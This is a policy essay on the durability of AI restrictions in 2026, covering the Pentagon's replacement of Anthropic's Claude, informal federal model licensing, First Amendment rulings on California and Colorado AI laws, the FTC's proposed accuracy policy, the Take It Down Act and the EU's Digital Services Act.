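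Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that the department was about two thirds of the way through the move off Anthropic's products, and in September that it had moved about 90% of classified work. A Korean summary of a BBC report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), says the Pentagon had stopped using the products by early October, later than planned because Claude was built into so many systems. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said on 11 October that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had taken over with no effect on operations. Smaller companies had benefited too, according to *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026), which describes defence startups suddenly getting calls from generals and investors.

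Michael told reporters that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. He and Sankar both had reasons to say the change went well. Vincent (2026) interviewed an anonymous official for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* who was less impressed with the Pentagon's own AI platform. The official paid for Claude at home and could finish in 20 minutes what took four hours at work. But the official mainly complained that the platform couldn't run AI agents or connect to an inbox, which doesn't show that the replacement models are worse.

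Michael also justified the change by saying that it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whichever company made it, because the leading model changes so often. The Pentagon would probably have added suppliers for that reason alone. But this doesn't explain why it removed Claude completely, since it could have kept Claude as one of several models. Even if Anthropic wins in court, the Pentagon may have little reason to go back.

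Anthropic's restrictions remain in its contracts with other customers, but they no longer limit the military, the customer they were written for. Whether the military is now free to do what Anthropic had forbidden depends on its terms with other suppliers.

### A popular refusal, at least for a while

Some consumers rewarded Anthropic. On 28 February, the day after Trump's ban, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. It had been outside the top 100 a month earlier.

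The dispute doesn't fully explain Claude's rise. The app had been climbing since early February, when Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl, and weeks of news coverage would help any little-known app. People might have downloaded it out of curiosity, to protest against Trump, or to leave OpenAI after its deal with the Pentagon.

App charts also measure recent downloads, not continued use. The jump in VPN use after Britain introduced age checks, for example, had mostly faded within four months. To show that the dispute won Anthropic lasting customers, we would need to know how many of the people who joined that weekend still used or paid for Claude months later, compared with people who joined at other times. Even a lasting gain among consumers might not make up for the business customers Anthropic says it lost.

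The surge is also poor evidence of what the wider public thought, because people who download an app in protest are a small, motivated group. Anthropic's survey from a few months before the dispute suggests that neither side could count on the public to trust it with the decision.

### The same government asks for more control

While the administration was punishing Anthropic for restricting the military, it also began to restrict AI. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order explicitly does not create a mandatory licence. Just Security, a legal journal, adds that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it relied on no existing law that would allow it.

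Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic presumably could not reliably tell which users were foreigners, so it had to remove the models for everyone. Both returned on 1 July, after 19 days, Fable 5 with the stricter classifier that Anthropic had trained in cooperation with the government.

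Two explanations for the withdrawal are plausible. Officials had a security reason to act, because someone had found a way around the old safeguards. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubts that the model seriously frightened them and sees the withdrawal as a continuation of the feud over military use.

OpenAI's treatment two weeks later makes a purely personal motive less likely. On 26 June the company confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concluded from this that the administration was not singling Anthropic out. The treatment was not equal, though, since OpenAI delayed a wider release while Anthropic had to withdraw products people were already using. OpenAI complied but said that such a process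 should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

By July, officials were also deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official denied that the government approves releases. The administration completed its voluntary framework in early August without publishing it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed American models with leading hacking abilities. It exempts American open-weight models, even though no one can recall them once people have downloaded them. Executives said skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns about the model emerged later.

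*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. People who usually disagree share this view. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued from the start that the June order would create involuntary licensing.

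### Do restrictions last longer when they are called security?

Government testing before release is the best evidence that they might. In December 2024, House Republicans listed it among the ways they said the Biden administration was building censorship into AI. Eighteen months later, a Republican president asked for similar access, and his officials used much stronger pressure to get it. Most critics of the new system complain about secret rules and arbitrary decisions, and comparatively few call it censorship.

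The renamed safety institute fits the same pattern, and the ruling in Washington partly does. The majority there accepted the Pentagon's judgement that there was a security risk, which a judge in San Francisco, ruling under a different law, had found to be a pretext. Judges often defer to officials on national security, which gives a government an advantage that a company can't get by calling its own restrictions "safety".

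But the policy changed along with the word. The tests that officials now ask for are mainly about hacking, and most people would want to prevent serious cyberattacks whatever the policy was called. The 2024 report grouped such tests with efforts to reduce biased answers, which are much more divisive. Isolating the effect of the name would require comparing the same restriction under both labels, which politicians rarely make possible. Calling a restriction security also doesn't guarantee that it lasts, as the short withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows.

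Officials can also use security as a cover for the kind of pressure that critics of censorship fear. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials who control a company's access to revenue can extract other concessions, including limits on speech. They could ask a company to make a model less "woke" in the same private meetings where they ask it to fix a hacking risk. While the framework remains unpublished, outsiders have little way to check whether officials ask only about security.

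## Which AI laws last once they are attacked as censorship?

American courts have been hardest on laws that restrict political deepfakes or make companies take positions on disputed subjects. Laws against sexual images made without consent have lasted, as have some rules that mainly require companies to disclose facts about their own products. Outside the courts, accusations of censorship have had less effect than they seem to. Colorado repealed most of its AI Act five weeks after Elon Musk's company xAI attacked it as forced ideology, but the state's leaders had wanted to rewrite it for two years because of its cost.

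### How closely a court looks

A law that makes a company publish something regulates the company's speech, so an American court must decide how strictly to examine the law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards, two of them named after Supreme Court cases.

| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show | Usual result |
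|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that restrict or require speech because of its content | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law falls |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Depends on the drafting |
| *Zauderer* | Required commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law stands |

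In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this, reasoning that a business has little interest in withholding a plain fact that its customers need.

The Court narrowed this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Although the notice was accurate, five of the nine justices held that *Zauderer* did not cover it, because it described the state's services instead of the centres' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

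Companies can now argue that a fact is too controversial for the government to make them state it. Courts disagree about how much controversy is enough. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's rule that shops warn customers about carrying phones in a pocket, because it didn't force shops to take sides in a heated political dispute. Courts later struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked food, because scientists disagreed about the danger.

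Those later rulings make compulsory warnings on AI harder to defend. Experts disagree about most of the serious risks, so a notice that a model might be dangerous would be easy to challenge. A notice describing the model's training data would be much harder to challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may already be more comfortable with disclosures about how a product works than with those that make a company criticise its own product, although no court has made this a formal rule.

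### Three fights over Californian laws

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), X challenged a California law that required large platforms to send the state regular reports on their moderation, including whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A district judge allowed the law under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit reversed and applied strict scrutiny, because the law made companies address what the judges called "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

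California's law required X to explain its definition of hate speech to the attorney general. It did not order X to remove anything, but a company under that requirement may well choose a definition the attorney general will like. In February 2025 the state agreed in a settlement not to enforce the disputed reporting requirements and paid about $345,000 towards X's legal costs. The law survived in a narrower form, and platforms still had to publish their terms of service.

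The charge of censorship fits California's election deepfake laws much better. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as Mr Reagan, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advert, using AI to imitate her voice. After Musk shared it, Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat like Harris, replied that manipulating a voice this way should be illegal and promised to sign a bill to ban it.

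California governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on deceptive election material in September 2024. AB 2839 allowed lawsuits against people who knowingly or recklessly spread such material close to a vote, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, sued. On 2 October Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he ruled against both laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*, finding that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

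AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a label in letters as large as the biggest text in the video. On Kohls's parody, that label would have filled the screen. The state was therefore restricting lawful political speech, and its governor had cited a joke about an ally as an example of what he wanted to ban. Mendez accepted that deepfakes can damage elections, but he thought answering false material with more speech was a less restrictive remedy. However, a correction may not reach voters in time if a convincing fake appears the night before the vote.

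AB 2013 has done better so far. Since 1 January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a short summary of their training data, including where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it contained copyrighted material or personal information. According to *xAI v. Bonta* (Simpson, 2026), xAI sued just before the law took effect.

xAI argued that the law's real purpose was to root out certain kinds of bias in training data. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. He found that the remarks about bias that xAI relied on came from a supporter's testimony, not from a legislator, and that nothing in the law asked about bias or tried to change a model's answers. A suspected political motive was not enough when the text of the law didn't reflect it.

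California's victory could still be overturned. Bernal thought the disclosures were probably factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has used the more lenient *Zauderer* test only where a state was correcting misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later. The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling could affect many other AI disclosure laws.

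### What Colorado passed and what it kept

Colorado's AI Act (SB 205), which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the first broad state law on the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. It required developers of AI systems used in these decisions, and the businesses using them, to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours someone because of a characteristic such as race or sex.

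"Impact" is the difficult word. Suppose a program that screens job applicants passes 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Nobody designed it to favor men, but US law calls the unequal outcome disparate impact. The program may be measuring a skill the job needs, or it may be lowering people's scores for career breaks unrelated to how well they would work.

Colorado postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. xAI sued on 9 April 2026. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) accused Colorado of using the law to build the state's opinions "into the very fabric of AI systems". The complaint pointed to an exception that let companies use AI to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that it would have to separate the discrimination Colorado disliked from the discrimination the state approved of,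 and alter its chatbot Grok to match.

The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes two arguments the department made under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It argued that liability for unequal outcomes would push developers to adjust results by race or sex, and that the diversity exception would let them discriminate on purpose. The Justice Department (2026) presented the move as a stand against "woke DEI ideology", but its legal argument was about discrimination, not speech.

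Three days later a magistrate judge issued an order based on an agreement between the parties. Many headlines described the order as blocking the law, but no judge had decided whether xAI was right. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that xAI would wait to ask for an injunction until the state had finished its rules or replaced the law. In return, Attorney General Phil Weiser would not enforce the law until two weeks after a ruling on that request.

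Lawmakers introduced a replacement, SB 189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

| SB 205 (2024) | SB 189 (2026) |
|---|---|
| A duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Dropped |
| Impact assessments and risk-management programmes | Dropped |
| Reports to the attorney general about risks of discrimination | Dropped |
| Notice whenever a consumer deals with any AI system | Notice only when AI helps make an important decision |
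| Explanation of an adverse decision, with a right to correct data and ask for human review | Kept, with less detail |
| Technical information from developers for the businesses using their systems | Kept, with less detail |
| Start on 30 June 2026 | Start on 1 January 2027 |

The second law is substantially weaker than the first, which required a company to look for discrimination before its system hurt anyone. Now a rejected applicant learns that AI was involved and may ask a person to look again, but can't see how the program treated everyone else. The privacy group EPIC adds in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that many likely users of such systems are exempt and that individuals can't sue. Existing civil rights law still forbids discrimination by machine, but discrimination is harder to prove without the tests that the first law required.

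### Ideology or cost?

Objections to SB 205's burden on business came long before the charge that it imposed an ideology. When Polis signed the bill, he expressed "reservations" about its effect on the technology industry and about companies having to follow different rules in every state. A month later he, Weiser and the bill's own sponsor promised to revise it. In May 2025 Polis and Weiser joined other leading Democrats in asking for a delay, and that August Weiser called the law "really problematic". xAI's complaint cites all of these statements as evidence that the law was flawed, but none of the passages it quotes mentions censorship.

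The main features of the rewrite also came before the lawsuit. Polis's working group published its proposal on 17 March 2026, three weeks before xAI sued, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that this version had already removed bias audits and detailed plans for reducing harm. Polis had gone further the year before by supporting a Republican attempt in Congress to ban state AI regulation for ten years.

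Colorado would probably have passed a similar rewrite without xAI's lawsuit, though the lawsuit may have helped. Lawmakers had tried and failed to amend the original act twice in 2025, then agreed within two weeks once a federal case was pending. But they also faced a deadline, since the session was about to end and the act would have taken effect in June. Brianna Titone, who co-sponsored the act, said in April that she expected a rewrite in time, and that leaving such a bill until the end of a session was normal in Colorado.

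The EU's AI Act has its own rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of those rules from August 2026 to December 2027. Supporters of the delay usually argued that technical standards were late and that compliance would burden European companies. Similar rules were therefore delayed even where the First Amendment does not apply and hardly anyone called them woke.

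xAI's charge was mostly weak as a description of the law. SB 205 covered decisions about jobs, loans and housing, not how a chatbot should discuss race. Its diversity exception allowed companies to widen an applicant pool but did not require them to. xAI's better argument was that some employers use Grok, a general-purpose model, to screen CVs, so a duty aimed at hiring could affect the model that everyone uses. A developer afraid of a $20,000 penalty per violation might make its model's answers more cautious on anything close to race or sex.

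### Washington's campaign against state laws

The lawsuit was part of a wider federal effort. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which criticised state AI laws and named Colorado's, saying that it could "force AI models to produce false results". An executive order can't repeal a state's law. Only Congress, or a court applying a valid federal rule, can displace one, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop the ten-year ban that Polis supported. The order used other kinds of pressure instead:

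- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to sue states.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and could withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. Cooper and colleagues noted in late April that the list was already weeks overdue.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, had 90 days to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require changes to AI's "truthful outputs".

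The FTC took more than twice that long. On 1 July 2026 it published a proposed policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the reasoning:

1. AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the most accurate and useful answer they can.
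2. Customers reasonably believe this.
3. A company that secretly trains a model to pursue some other goal therefore deceives them. The FTC's example is "ideologically motivated distortions" in the answer to a factual question, such as changes meant to correct "historical injustices".
4. A state law can't excuse the deception. If complying with a state law would require it, federal law overrides the state's.

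Ordinary errors don't count, because the company didn't intend them. A company can also protect itself by disclosing the slant, but a line buried in its terms of service might not be enough. The FTC still objected to Colorado's rewritten law because it might make developers liable when their customers discriminate.

Part of this theory is conventional. If a company advertised a neutral encyclopedia and secretly altered the facts, most people would call that deceptive, whatever the company's politics. A neutral regulator could apply the same rule to xAI. xAI says in its complaint that Grok answers "to only evidence and reason", but a change to Grok's instructions in 2025 made it bring up "white genocide" unprompted.

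Critics reply that the proposal itself polices speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) compares it to a policy for newspapers. An agency would announce that papers promise the truth, then require any paper with an undisclosed agenda to change its editing or print a warning that satisfies the agency. The comments also argue that a model has no unaltered version to return to, because a language model only continues text before a developer trains it to behave usefully, and every later step involves somebody's judgement about what a good answer is.

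The three groups' most persuasive evidence is the FTC's choice of examples. The FTC warns about companies that put "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy, which treats one side of a political argument as suspect. The groups point out that a later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on vaccines or climate change, and say they would oppose that too. They also fear jawboning, since a vague rule lets officials pressure a company without bringing a case.

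The factual premise that correcting bias makes a system less accurate is also disputed. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects it. In the hiring example, a program that stopped penalising irrelevant career breaks would become fairer and better at picking good workers. But if the program was measuring a necessary skill, forcing equal pass rates could make it less accurate. The FTC's theory works only in the second kind of case.

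The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to release the proposal for public comment and took comments until 31 July. In mid-August, its list of AI statements still contained only the proposed version, and it does not appear to have adopted a final one since. Even a final version would only state how the FTC interprets existing law. A court would not have to agree, and a later commission could withdraw it.

### Laws against sexual images

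The Take It Down Act has lasted, though free-speech groups attacked it too. The 2025 law made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, and since 19 May 2026 it has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

Critics such as EFF objected mainly to the removal rule. A platform with two days to decide has a strong incentive to delete content before checking the request, and the act has no serious penalty for false requests. Trump strengthened their case somewhat when he told Congress that he would use the bill himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". A politician could try to use the rule against an unflattering picture that isn't sexual. The censorship charge is therefore a reasonable prediction about the removal rule, but a weak objection to the criminal ban.

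The House nevertheless passed the act by 409 votes to 2, and the Senate passed it unanimously. No court appears to have blocked it. The supreme courts of Vermont and Minnesota had already upheld bans on sharing real intimate images without consent, even under strict scrutiny, because they considered the victims' privacy a compelling interest. It is less certain whether that reasoning covers fakes, which reveal nothing true about a person.

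California's election laws and laws against sexual deepfakes both cover fake images of real people. A fake video of a candidate may be a lie, a joke or an argument, and a judge has to protect the last two, whereas a sexual fake of a private person seldom contributes to public debate.

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps, adopted after the scandal over Grok's images of women, began to apply on 2 December 2026. Lawmakers added it to the AI Act through the same amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, at a time when they were relaxing AI rules in general. The ban has proved popular with legislators, but it is only a few days old and its enforcement has not yet been seriously tested.

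### A safety law that asks for documents

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such disasters, much as Colorado's first law required reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

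SB 53 avoids most of the features that defeated other laws. It doesn't dictate what a model says or require a company to define hate speech, and companies write their own safety plans. Several of the largest had already published similar plans voluntarily, so compliance required little change, and Anthropic supported the bill. Opponents talked much more about conflicting state rules than about speech, so SB 53 is poor evidence of how well a law survives being attacked as censorship.

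It could still face that charge in court. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a Ninth Circuit ruling against a California law that required online services to report on risks to children. The court thought the reports forced businesses to give opinions about which content was harmful. A company could make the same argument about an assessment of catastrophic risk. The state would answer that nobody disputes whether mass death is harmful, and that the plan describes how a company handles its own product. That answer is fairly good, but the rulings on glyphosate and acrylamide show that scientific disagreement alone can defeat a disclosure requirement.

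### Europe's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has faced more American hostility than any other European technology law. It requires online platforms to act on reports of illegal content, explain to users why their posts were removed, and let them appeal. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

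In July 2025 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee called the EU's Digital Services Act a "foreign censorship threat". They argued that platforms prefer one set of rules for the whole world, so European demands affect what Americans can post. In December the European Commission fined X €120 million. Before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance had complained that Europe was punishing X for not engaging in censorship. Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law.

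Vance's description of the fine was wrong. The Commission penalised X for selling blue check marks that users could mistake for verified identity, for a poor public record of its advertisements, and for obstructing researchers' access to data. None of these findings required X to remove a post. The broader criticism is stronger, because a platform can't know in advance what a regulator will regard as a risk to public debate, and deleting borderline posts is the easy way to be safe. But the right to an explanation and an appeal gives users a remedy that American law doesn't provide when their lawful posts disappear.

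American pressure has not led to the repeal of the DSA, and the Commission opened another investigation under it in January 2026, after Grok's images spread on X. The critics who call the law censorship have no vote in Europe. Repeal would take a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and the agreement of most member governments, and few European politicians want to look as if they gave in to Washington. Trade threats could still lead to smaller fines or slower investigations without any change to the law's text.

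### Does a change of party explain more?

Most of the explanations political scientists give for why laws and orders end do not involve the words opponents use. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), Sharece Thrower examined US executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013 and found that presidents were more likely to revoke orders from predecessors whose political views differed from their own.

A new president can easily reverse AI policy made by executive order. Joe Biden's order of October 2023, which among other things required companies to report safety tests of their largest models to the government, lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and three days later called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That charge gave him a justification, but a new president from the other party would probably have revoked the order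 anyway. Trump's successor could just as easily revoke his orders on woke AI and state AI laws.

Statutes are harder to remove. *After Enactment* (Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, 2010) tracked every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. Programmes were more likely to end or shrink the more the party balance in Congress differed from that of the Congress that created them. This suggests the Take It Down Act is secure, since nearly everyone in both parties voted for it and no election is likely to bring its opponents to power. But the study covers spending programmes, which have recipients who will defend them, and a rule on AI may have no such group behind it.

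A change of party can't explain what happened to the state laws. Democrats controlled Colorado's government in both 2024 and 2026, under the same governor. They also held California throughout, where a judge struck down the state's election laws for conflicting with the Constitution and federal law. The change of party in Washington mattered in Colorado because it put the Justice Department on xAI's side, but by then the state was already preparing to retreat from its law.

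Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) explains Colorado better. Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it changes what people have invested in and whom they depend on. Airline deregulation survived because new airlines and routes grew up around it, which made the old system hard to restore. The US tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes but left the lobbyists in place, and they gradually won new loopholes.

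Colorado's first AI Act never took effect, so no company had built its business around the required tests and no rejected applicant had used one to win a case. Its opponents could already estimate what it would cost them, but the people it would have protected did not know that they would benefit. The EU's Digital Services Act has been in effect for several years, long enough for regulators and compliance departments to become established and for users to rely on its appeals.

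The causation may run partly the other way, since laws with weak opponents are more likely to take effect. Even so, repeated delay looks like a warning sign. Each postponement of SB 205 was a response to a complaint about cost and gave critics more time to act before anyone had a reason to defend the law.
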